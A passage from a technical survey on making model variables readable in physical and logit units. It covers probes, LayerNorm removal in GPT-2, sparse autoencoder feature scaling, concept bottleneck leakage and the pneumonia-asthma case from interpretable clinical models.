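| Both | 0.94 | 0.75 | 95.0% |

Labels for the robot's state made that state far more readable but barely improved planning. Labels for changes improved planning much more but did little for readability. Choosing between these two versions by their probe scores would therefore have meant choosing the worse planner. With both kinds of label, success on three tasks with a real robot rose from 60.0 to 79.3 per cent, at 50 trials per task.

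PSG-JEPA's latent states are easier to probe, but they still have no particular units. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) makes some latent variables the physical quantities themselves. Its model, PIWM, converts an image into positions, speeds and angles, and uses equations to predict their next values. The designer supplies the form of the equations, and training finds their unknown constants.

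The labels can be rough. On a track 4 metres long, a label with a width of 10 per cent only locates the cart to within a 40-centimetre interval, whose centre may be up to 20 centimetres from the true position. In the experiments these errors were random, so they largely cancelled out over many images. A sensor that always read 20 centimetres too far to the right would move the model's zero point by the same amount, and nothing in the training data would reveal the error.

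In two simulated games and a simulated racing car, PIWM predicted the physical state 30 steps ahead more accurately than networks without built-in equations. Mao and colleagues also report that it recovered the true constants in both games with low error. In one of the games, Cart Pole, these constants are the masses of a cart and of the pole balancing on it, the pole's length, and the force that pushes the cart. The motion alone cannot determine the masses and the force, because the equations contain only their ratios. A 1-kilogram cart with a 0.1-kilogram pole and a force of 10 newtons moves exactly like a 2-kilogram cart with a 0.2-kilogram pole and a force of 20 newtons. Something else must have set the overall scale, such as the values from which training started. For a real cart, weighing it would set the scale.

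PSG-JEPA needs exact readings from the robot but no equations, and it improved the robot's performance. PIWM works with vague labels but needs the equations, and its forecasts are in metres and degrees, so a person can read them directly. Mao and colleagues expect PIWM's learned constants to absorb part of any effect the equations omit, such as tyre slip, much as the friction coefficient did on the sloping road.

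### Places, dates and numbers in language models

Probes can also find quantities in models that have learned only from text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the Llama 2 language models the names of places, historical figures and artworks, and trained linear probes on the activations. The probes recovered dates, as well as latitudes and longitudes accurate enough to draw a recognisable map of the world. As with any probe, the units, here degrees and years, came from the labels used in training it.

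Holding out random places is a fairly easy test, because a probe can learn which activations occur for places in France and then put every French town near the middle of the country. When Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole regions, the probes did clearly worse, though still better than chance, so part of their accuracy had come from recognising the region.

Numbers are harder to read with linear probes. Levy and Geva (2024) found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that language models represent each digit separately, as a position on a circle where 9 is next to 0. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe numbers as represented on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

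A linear probe for the value mostly follows the straight part and can miss exact digits that the circles contain. Probes for the separate digits recover more, but misreading one digit can turn 472 into 473 or 972. The average error is therefore a poor guide to a typical reading, and reporting how often each digit is right is more useful.

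## Reading magnitudes inside a transformer

A probe needs labels, and nobody has labels for most of what a language model computes. Researchers therefore often judge the importance of a part of the model by the size of the vector it adds, assuming that larger vectors matter more. This can fail because the same vector can have a large effect on one word and a small effect on the next.

Nearly all language models are transformers. For each token (a word or part of one), a transformer keeps a list of activations called the *residual stream*. The list starts as a vector that stands for the token, and each layer adds to it twice. *Attention heads* add information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network adds the result of processing each token separately. A matrix called the *unembedding* turns the final list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

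Since the stream is a sum, all contributions to it share a unit. But the activations inside an attention head don't have a fixed scale, even relative to each other. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that only the product of a head's value and output matrices affects the model's output. This is another case of rescaling freedom, so it is better to compare sizes in the stream than inside a head.

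### Folding LayerNorm into the next weights

The layers don't read the stream directly. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, first applies LayerNorm:

LN(**x**) = **γ** ⊙ (**x** − μ)/σ + **β**

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of this one vector, and **γ** and **β** are a learned gain and offset. Write **x̂** for (**x** − μ)/σ, and suppose that the next step multiplies by a matrix *W* and adds a bias **b**. Then

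*W*(**γ** ⊙ **x̂** + **β**) + **b** = (*W* diag(**γ**)) **x̂** + (*W***β** + **b**)

Multiplying each column of *W* by the matching gain and adding *W***β** to the bias gives the same result without a separate gain or offset. Anyone studying the model can do this once, after training.

Subtracting the mean is a linear operation too, so neighbouring weights can absorb it. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives an exact replacement for LayerNorm when it directly follows a linear layer. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

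The division by σ remains because LayerNorm computes a new σ for every token, even after training, so no fixed set of weights can absorb it. If a head adds 6 to one entry of the stream, the next layer receives a contribution of 2 when σ is 3, but only 1 when σ is 6.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium reaches a length of about 3,600, close to ten times the length of the other tokens' vectors.

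The division also removes the stream's size from each layer's input, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls layernorm blindness. If the whole stream doubles, a layer still adds the same vector, which is half as large relative to the stream.

### Measuring effects in logits

The final logits do have a natural unit. The model converts them into probabilities with softmax, so the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. After "The key to the cabinets", a model might give "is" a logit 1 higher than "are". The odds are then e¹, or about 2.72, to 1 in favour of "is". With a difference of 2, they are about 7.39 to 1. Kim and colleagues call a logit difference dimensionless because its exponential is a ratio of probabilities, which no change of internal units may alter.

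The same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. Adding 1 to one token's logit and leaving the rest alone raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but a probability of 1 per cent to only 2.7 per cent. If a program divides the logits by a temperature of 2, a difference of 1 in the original logits multiplies the odds by only 1.65, instead of 2.72. A logit describes the model's output, whereas a calibrated probability matches how often something happens in the world.

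*Direct logit attribution* expresses a component's contribution in this unit. Let **u** be the difference between the unembedding's weights for "is" and for "are", with LayerNorm's gain and mean subtraction folded in. Apart from a constant, the logit difference is **u** · **x**/σ. Because **x** is a sum, a component that added the vector **c** accounts for

**u** · **c**/σ

logits, provided that σ keeps the value it had with all components present. This proviso is an approximation, because removing a component usually changes σ. The table shows three invented components of a stream with **u** · **x** = 12 and σ = 4, which gives a logit difference of 3.

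| Component | **u** · **c** | Attribution with σ held at 4 | σ without the component | Logit difference without it | Actual direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8/4 = 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 8/3.2 = 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12/3 = 4 | −1 |

The attribution is right for A and twice too large for B. It misses C entirely, even though C makes the stream larger and so lowers the model's confidence by one logit. Some neurons in real models work like C, and researchers call them *confidence neurons*.

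Baroni and colleagues measured the error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. On average, the attribution was off by 49 per cent of the size of the direct effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 30 to 66 per cent. A listed attribution of 1.0 logits should therefore not be treated as accurate to two decimal places. The direct effect is also only part of a head's influence, since it leaves out what later layers do with the vector the head added.

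Rankings may be more robust than amounts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) normalises each direction separately rather than as part of the full stream, which it describes as an approximation. Its findings were qualitatively the same with and without the normalisation in a comparison across 128 attention heads of Gemma-2-9B.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If σ were the same for every token, the following weights could absorb it as well, and a given contribution to the final stream would change the logits by the same amount at every token. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried to produce such a model by replacing σ with its average over 16 texts. Doing this in all layers at once broke GPT-2 Small beyond repair, so Heimersheim removed one normalisation at a time and trained the model briefly in between. The first token and end-of-text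 markers have a much larger spread, so Heimersheim initially gave them a separate constant and later phased it out. The process took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one GPU.

Researchers measure such a model by its loss in nats, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss is 0.05 nats higher, the geometric mean of *p* is about 5 per cent lower. On OpenWebText, Heimersheim's best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000, which is better than the original's 3.095 only because the extra training was on the same kind of text. A copy with LayerNorm and equally long training reached 2.966. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 per cent, the scores were 29.5 per cent without LayerNorm and 30.0 per cent with it.

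Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. An early version worked for the small model but not for larger ones, so they added a penalty on differences in spread between tokens. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | More training, with LayerNorm | More training, without LayerNorm | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
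| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Removing LayerNorm makes the model slightly worse, and longer training did not fix this. The model also fails badly on a few sequences. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were 1.09 and 1.01. Nearly all of the difference in means came from a few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. It disappeared when Baroni and colleagues left out sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. This may be because LayerNorm shrinks an unusually large vector, whereas with a fixed divisor the vector's size carries through to the logits.

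Removing LayerNorm helped one interpretability method but not another. The error of direct logit attribution fell from 49 per cent to zero because the two calculations become identical when σ can't change. *Attribution patching* uses a slope to estimate how the output would change if one replaced an activation with its value from another text. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of this method's inaccuracy, but the method was no more accurate in the models without LayerNorm, so the error probably comes from other nonlinear parts.

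Removing LayerNorm also disrupted how GPT-2 Medium regulates its confidence. Disabling the three main confidence neurons no longer had any effect, and the model without LayerNorm was overconfident, with its average calibration error rising from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Studying the altered model will therefore not reveal what the original does by changing the size of its residual stream. Baroni and colleagues advise caution about applying findings from one model to the other, and Heimersheim doesn't expect anyone to remove LayerNorm from a model in commercial use.

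Later work has improved the procedure. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisations from a GPT-2-sized model with modified attention, and the loss rose by only 0.0087 nats. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) fades the normalisations out during training. It reports that the last one, just before the unembedding, is the hardest to remove because it anchors the scale of the output. That normalisation also determines how many logits a contribution is worth.

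### The strength of a feature in a sparse autoencoder

Single entries of the stream rarely correspond to anything a person would name, so researchers look for more meaningful directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called *features*, and rebuilds each activation vector from the few that are active:

**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

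The encoder computes the strengths *f*, most of which are zero, and the decoder stores the directions **d**. One feature might be active when the subject of a sentence is plural.

Rescaling freedom applies here too, because doubling **d**₁ and halving *f*₁ leaves the sum unchanged. A strength of 8 therefore means nothing by itself. The usual remedy is to fix the length of every **d** at 1, so that a strength of 8 means the feature adds a vector of length 8. If the autoencoder reads the final stream, one can also convert the strength into logits. With **u** · **d** = 0.5 and σ = 4, the feature contributes 8 × 0.5/4 = 1 logit, again with σ held fixed.

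Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* is a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 language models. In the technical paper of the same name, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) divide the raw activation vectors by a constant *C*, because the vectors' lengths vary by orders of magnitude between layers. They choose *C* for each place in the model so that the scaled vectors have a mean squared length of 1, which lets them use the same training settings throughout. They also reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step.

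After training, they fold the constant back into the autoencoder so that it accepts raw activations. One way to do this is to multiply all biases and activation thresholds by *C* and leave the directions unchanged. Every strength is then *C* times larger. If *C* is 200, a strength of 0.04 in training becomes 8 in the released version, and the directions still have length 1. Since the typical vector has a length of about 200, a strength of 8 is about 4 per cent of that length. In a layer where *C* is 2,000, the same strength would be only 0.4 per cent, so strengths from different layers are comparable only after dividing each by its own layer's *C*.

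Folding is convenient for users, but it can lose the constant. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) continued training autoencoders from the first Gemma Scope release and had to undo the folding without knowing *C*. Users can estimate *C* by measuring the length of the activations on similar text, but publishing this one number with each autoencoder would be easier.

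Not everyone follows the same convention. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) arrives at much the same result as Gemma Scope 2, by folding the mean and standard deviation into the weights, setting the decoder directions to length 1 and rescaling the encoder to compensate. Two other works from 2026 define strength differently:

- *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) standardises each entry of the stream separately for training, though its main experiments on changing activations use the original scale. If two entries have standard deviations of 1 and 10, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 in the scaled space but length 8 in the stream, while (0.8, 0.6) has length 6. Equal strengths then stand for unequal lengths.
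- *ScopeSAE* (2026) standardises every token's vector by its own mean and standard deviation, and stores both for converting back. A strength of 1 stands for a length of 3 in one token and 6 in another. This makes it harder to compare lengths in the stream, but may reflect more closely what the next layer receives, since LayerNorm performs the same division.

A strength copied from one of these works into another would be wrong with no visible sign of the error, so each strength needs to be published with its scaling rule.

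### Strong features and important features

A feature's strength doesn't show how much the feature matters, even when that strength is a proper length. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few enormous activations cause between 70 and 99.9 per cent of all variance in the middle layers to lie along a single direction.

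An autoencoder can reproduce a component of length 10 along that direction with one feature of strength 10, or with two features of strength 10 that point 60 degrees to either side. Each of the two contributes 5 along the direction, and their sideways parts of 8.7 cancel. A common type of autoencoder limits only the number of active features, so training may settle on either solution. If it settles on the pair, removing one feature does a lot of damage, mainly because the other's sideways part no longer cancels, and this makes the removed feature look important.

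Delisle and Tan found that such features dominate importance rankings. In five of the models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. For 50 features chosen at random, the figure was 19 to 27. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on total strength, which is lower for one feature of strength 10 than for two of that strength, raised the share of top features with a match from 6 to 95 per cent.

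The dominant direction also inflates the usual quality score, the share of variance explained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall, but only 67 per cent of the variance outside that direction. Dividing all activations by one constant can't correct this, because it leaves each direction's share of the variance unchanged. Delisle and Tan instead remove the direction before training and add it back to the output afterwards. With this change, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top features in the affected models had a match.

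In experiments too, a vector's length is an uncertain guide to its effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, changed a group of features to make a model switch from "is" to "are" or the reverse. They computed the feature strengths in two ways, which gave two slightly different vectors to add to the stream, and tested whether both had the same effect. To compare them fairly, they rescaled the second vector to match the first, either in total length or in how much it changed the model's output probabilities, measured in nats.

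On 304 inputs to a Llama model, the two vectors' effects differed by an average of 0.181 logits after matching length and 0.021 after matching the output change. With length matched, the second vector failed to cause 11 of the 175 decision switches that the first caused, and it caused one new switch. With the output change matched, every decision was the same. However, matching the output change has an advantage because it uses the same outputs it is judged on. On 24 inputs about gender ("himself" or "herself"), matching length separately at each token worked best, with a difference of 0.012 logits. A claim that one feature has more effect than another "at equal strength" is therefore incomplete unless it states which quantity was matched.

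### A transformer with a stream of constant size

Kim and colleagues designed their Gauge-Canonical Transformer to avoid the varying spread. It applies the unit rules of *Neural Dimensional Analysis* and rescales the stream to a root mean square of 1 after every addition. Before adding a layer's contribution, the model removes the part that points along the current stream, rescales the rest to a root mean square of 1 and multiplies it by a learned number α.

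This reduced accuracy only slightly. Among eight architectures with 124 million parameters, the model ranked third, with a loss 0.023 nats above the best. At 51 million parameters, it trained stably over a sixteenfold range of learning rates. When settings chosen for 8 layers were reused for 48, it reached a loss of 3.90, compared with 4.24 for nGPT (an earlier design that also normalises the stream) and 4.60 for a standard transformer.

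The differences were largest when Kim and colleagues stored the stream at low precision, or *quantised* it. An 8-bit format has 127 steps on each side of zero. If one token's vector is eight times as large as the rest and all tokens share a scale, the others have only about 16 of those steps. The table gives the rise in loss for models with 1 billion parameters.

| Architecture | Loss before | 8 bits, shared scale | 8 bits, one scale per token | 4 bits, one scale per token |
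|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Pre-LN) | 2.759 | +3.018 | +0.049 | +7.101 |
| LLaMA-style | 2.744 | +5.513 | +0.030 | +5.474 |
| QK-Norm | 2.737 | +5.426 | +0.021 | +5.230 |
| nGPT | 2.751 | +0.032 | +0.008 | +4.661 |
| Gauge-Canonical | 2.756 | +0.009 | +0.001 | +0.739 |

Giving each token its own scale removes most of the 8-bit problem in the ordinary models, so a redesign isn't the only solution. The new model was also less robust than the standard transformer when Kim and colleagues instead quantised the weights and the inputs of the linear layers to 8 bits. Its loss rose by 0.079 nats, compared with 0.028 for the standard transformer.

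These results all concern stability, and no experiment tested whether the design makes the model's variables easier for people to read. It might make the sizes of contributions easier to compare across tokens, though. Each contribution is at right angles to the stream, so rescaling after the addition divides by √(1 + α²), apart from small numerical safeguards, and this number is the same for every token. A contribution of a given size would then count equally for all tokens at that point, as it does in GPT-2 without LayerNorm. The reader would still have to find out what the contribution represents.

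## Testing labelled variables and using them to find faults

A variable with the right unit can still have the wrong name. Testing the name can catch this error, and a failed test often points to a fault in the data or the model that accuracy scores would not show.

### Five tests, starting with the cheapest

Suppose a house-price network reads photographs, and one of its internal variables has the label "floor area, m²".

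Range and sign checks need no new data. Most floor areas lie between about 20 and 500 square metres, and increasing the floor area should raise the predicted price. If the variable has the value 969 for a house of 90 square metres, it is in square feet. These checks miss wrong values that are still plausible, such as another house's floor area.

Balance checks use a relation that must hold between several variables. If the network also estimates the area of every room and corridor, those areas should add up to the floor area. Passing is only weak evidence that the variables are correct when the network's design enforces the balance, as it did in the network for fibre-reinforced plastic, whose internal stresses disagreed with the true ones.

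The next test compares the variable with independent measurements, such as a surveyor's figures for 100 houses that were not used in training. The builder fits a line, measured area = *a* + *b* × variable. If the label is correct, *a* is near 0 and *b* is near 1. A *b* of 0.093 again indicates that the variable is in square feet, and an *a* of 15 with a *b* of 1 means that the zero point is off by 15 square metres. This kind of comparison revealed that PECAN was discarding winter snow as "losses". As with a probe, the builder should also compare the error with a baseline.

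A variable labelled as floor area might agree fairly well with the surveyor even if it counts windows, because larger houses have more windows. Changing the input in a known way shows which of the two it tracks. A floor-area variable should rise by 20 between photographs taken before and after an owner adds a 20-square-metre extension, and it should not change when the owner replaces one wide window with three narrow ones.

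In the last test, intervention, the builder overwrites the variable and runs the rest of the network. Raising the value from 90 to 100 should raise the predicted price by roughly the local price of ten square metres. Replacing the network's estimates with the surveyor's figures should, on average, bring the predicted prices closer to the real ones. A variable can pass the other tests and fail this one, because the later layers may hardly use it or may use it for something other than floor area.

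### Correcting a model that grades knee X-rays

Some models are built for intervention. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict quantities people have named, called *concepts*, and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. In their main experiment, the networks predicted the severity of arthritis in a knee on a scale from 0 to 3. They used ten concepts that radiologists use to grade X-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The data included 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients.

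The two parts of such a model can be trained in three ways:

- *Independent* training fits the second part to the radiologists' concept values.
- *Sequential* training fits the first part, then fits the second part to its predictions.
- *Joint* training fits both at once and minimises the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the concepts.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task. The typical error was 0.44 grades with independent training and 0.42 with the other two methods, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The concept predictions were off by about 0.53 standard deviations, while linear probes on the ordinary network were off by 0.68. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on a second task, identifying 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes. The bottleneck models misclassified 20 to 24 per cent of photographs, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary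 network.

Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist correcting the model by replacing predicted concepts with their recorded values. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate, as expected, since its second part had been trained on recorded values.

A correction has to be in the model's units, and Koh and colleagues had standardised the concepts. If joint space narrowing had a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, a radiologist's "0" would have to be entered as −0.75, because an input of 0 would mean average narrowing. Choosing the value was harder in the bird models, because the second part took unbounded scores instead of probabilities, and no score corresponds exactly to "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes"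 and the 5th for "no". When they connected the second part to probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

Two of Koh and colleagues' results show why a builder can't skip the intervention test. A joint model with λ set to 0.01 instead of 1 became slightly less accurate when given the true concepts. Replacing a model's second part with a linear one made corrections less effective, even where the concept predictions were identical. They could not explain this second result.

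Radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in participants who at some point met the standard X-ray threshold for arthritis in at least one knee. The dataset used 0 for everyone else, so a 0 for bone spurs could mean either that there were none or that no radiologist had checked for them.

### When a value carries more than its label

A true correction can make a prediction worse because of *leakage*, which means that a labelled variable carries information its label does not mention. A network can do this while still getting every concept right. Suppose a jointly trained house-price model has a single concept, "has a garden", with values between 0 and 1, but prices also depend on the street. Training might settle on these values:

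| | Ordinary street | Expensive street |
|---|---|---|
| No garden | 0.1, for a price of 250,000 euros | 0.3, for a price of 350,000 euros |
| Garden | 0.9, for a price of 300,000 euros | 0.7, for a price of 400,000 euros |

Rounding the value gives the right answer about the garden in all four cases. But suppose the network fails to detect the garden of a house in an expensive street. It computes a value of 0.3 and a price of 350,000 euros, which is 50,000 too low. A surveyor then corrects the value to 1. The second part treats 1 much like 0.9 and returns 300,000 euros, which is 100,000 too low, so the correction doubles the error.

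In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in the knee data by training models with only one concept each. One concept gives little information about the grade, so these models should have predicted it poorly. The table gives their errors in grades.

| Model | One concept (range over ten models) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
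| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Second part given the recorded concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models predicted the grade almost as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than the recorded value of that one concept allows. The number labelled "bone spurs" must therefore have also contained a good deal of information about the grade itself.

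Joint training makes leakage easy, because errors in the grade also adjust the first part. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer was "no" for every image. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. It was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the probabilities varied with the shape of the digit, and the second network used this variation.

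They also built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two of the concepts are "yes". They gave a jointly trained model labels for only two of the concepts and measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. Knowing only two of the concepts leaves a quarter of such pairs tied, so the best possible AUC from those two alone is 0.875. The model reached 0.999, which was possible only because its variables for the two labelled concepts also carried information about the third. Adding an unlabelled variable for the missing concept didn't reliably help. Neither did forcing the variables to be uncorrelated, since uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other.

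### Preventing leakage or living with it

Independent training is the simplest remedy. The second part is trained without the leaked information, so it can't learn to use it. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that no other method then available met all the aims of a concept bottleneck. Another option, used by the "hard" models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the garden example, rounding would remove the information about the street. With equal numbers of each kind of house, every house with a garden would be priced at 350,000 euros, which is wrong by 50,000 in both streets.

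Rounding does not completely solve the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, carried more information about the images than one might expect. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) similarly shows that once the number of random concepts is of the order of the number of dimensions in the image representation, the classes very probably remain separable. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts mean anything. The paper's proposed design replaces the single bottleneck with a tree of small decisions, each with its own concepts. A tree with *m* decisions would need about *m* times as many random concepts to keep the classes separable.

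Builders can also reduce leakage during training. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that raising λ reduces it, but that models may learn the main task poorly when λ is above about 10. When the concept labels lacked information needed for the task, the models tended to store it in the concepts they had. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on leakage to the training error. The leakage score fell from 0.208 to 0.145 and the concept error halved, but most of the leakage remained.

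A low leakage score can mean that the model doesn't use the concept to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098. A third design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Correcting a concept that the model doesn't use is also unlikely to improve its answer.

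By 2026, part of the debate had moved from how to remove leakage to when it does harm. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that where the concepts are incomplete, a model can leak, stay accurate and still respond properly to corrections, as long as the corrections leave the leaked information in place. Some designs compute a "yes" version and a "no" version of each concept for every input, and a correction swaps one for the other. In the garden example, the surveyor's correction would then replace 0.3 with 0.7 instead of 1, and the price would be right. This is a good solution for someone who wants better predictions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to read the variable, because 0.7 still isn't the probability of a garden. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) raises this problem for leaking concepts in general. It still isn't settled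 when leakage does harm. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (October 2026) lists several ways of making corrections more effective, including passing a correction on to related concepts and querying an expert about a concept.

The same issue arises in language models trained with labelled concepts. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes models trained on text annotated with more than 33,000 concepts. Each activation vector is a sum of known concepts, concepts the model discovered, and a remainder, so each part's contribution to a logit can be calculated exactly. The known part may still contain information that its labels don't mention. Training therefore discourages overlap between the known and discovered parts, and Guide Labs reports that larger models separate them better. The company made these measurements on its own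 models, and none of its four measures tests whether correcting a concept corrects the output.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known fault found by reading a model involves a variable with a correct unit and accurate data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another system in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

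Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Sending these patients home because of the model's predictions would have taken away the care that kept their risk low. Testing on held-out patients could not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same care.

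The project's researchers knew several ways to fix how the neural networks handled asthma. They still chose logistic regression over the networks because they had no way to find any similar errors that no readable rule had happened to expose.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up one curve per input, plus ten terms for pairs of inputs:

log odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + …

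Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a value above zero means a higher risk than the baseline. On records of 14,199 patients, the model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests, a less readable method, at 0.846. Readability therefore did not reduce performance in this comparison.

The model had learned the asthma pattern too, but now anyone could see it as a curve that fell where it should have risen. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the earlier project had not noticed. An expert can delete such a term, or redraw it with a positive value, without changing the rest of the model. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found that asthma was associated with 20 per cent lower odds of death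 in pneumonia records, or −0.22 in log odds. Deleting a term of that size would raise a predicted risk of 10 per cent to 12.2 per cent. This is still not the risk for an untreated patient with asthma. The records contain few such patients, so that risk has to come from medical knowledge.

Editing the curve after training is better than removing asthma from the data and retraining. If asthma and chronic lung disease often occur together, the retrained model could shift part of asthma's effect onto lung disease, where it would be harder to recognise.

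Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what the prediction is for. In his slides, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but says that it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The output should be labelled "risk of death given the care that such patients usually received", not just "risk of death".

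### Jumps at round numbers

The curves also exposed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve was high at both ends and had no detail between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The recorded rate was 0 for 91 per cent of patients, meaning that nobody had measured it or that it was normal. Zeros in the results of a blood test for urea had the same meaning.

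The curve for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 may have changed people's insurance and how soon they saw a doctor, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They warn that the jump at 86 may be an accident of the data. An apparent fall in risk above 100 is based on very few patients and is probably not real.

Lengerich and colleagues turned this kind of reading into a systematic search. Suppose that the risk of death rises smoothly with blood sodium, and that doctors start an effective treatment at exactly 150 units. The curve might then drop from 20 per cent just below 150 to 12 per cent just above it, which suggests that patients slightly below the threshold might also have benefited from treatment. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the curve instead peaks and then declines gradually.

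One test checks for jumps by replacing the curve around each possible threshold with a straight line and measuring how much less probable the recorded deaths become under the model. The other checks for places where a rising curve turns downwards, but not for dips, since a dip usually marks the healthy range. Repeating the fit on resampled patients shows which features are stable.

They applied the method to three sets of intensive-care records covering about three decades at one hospital. In all three, the risk of death fell once sodium exceeded 150 milliequivalents per litre, and patients above 155 died less often than similar patients at 145. For creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, the newest records showed the highest risk at a moderately raised level of 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre. Treatment records supported the explanation, showing that doctors gave more water and electrolytes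 at high sodium levels and that the use of continuous kidney replacement therapy rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. Some older patterns had faded, including jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60. The records are observational, so they can't prove that earlier treatment would save lives, but doctors can use them to decide what to investigate.

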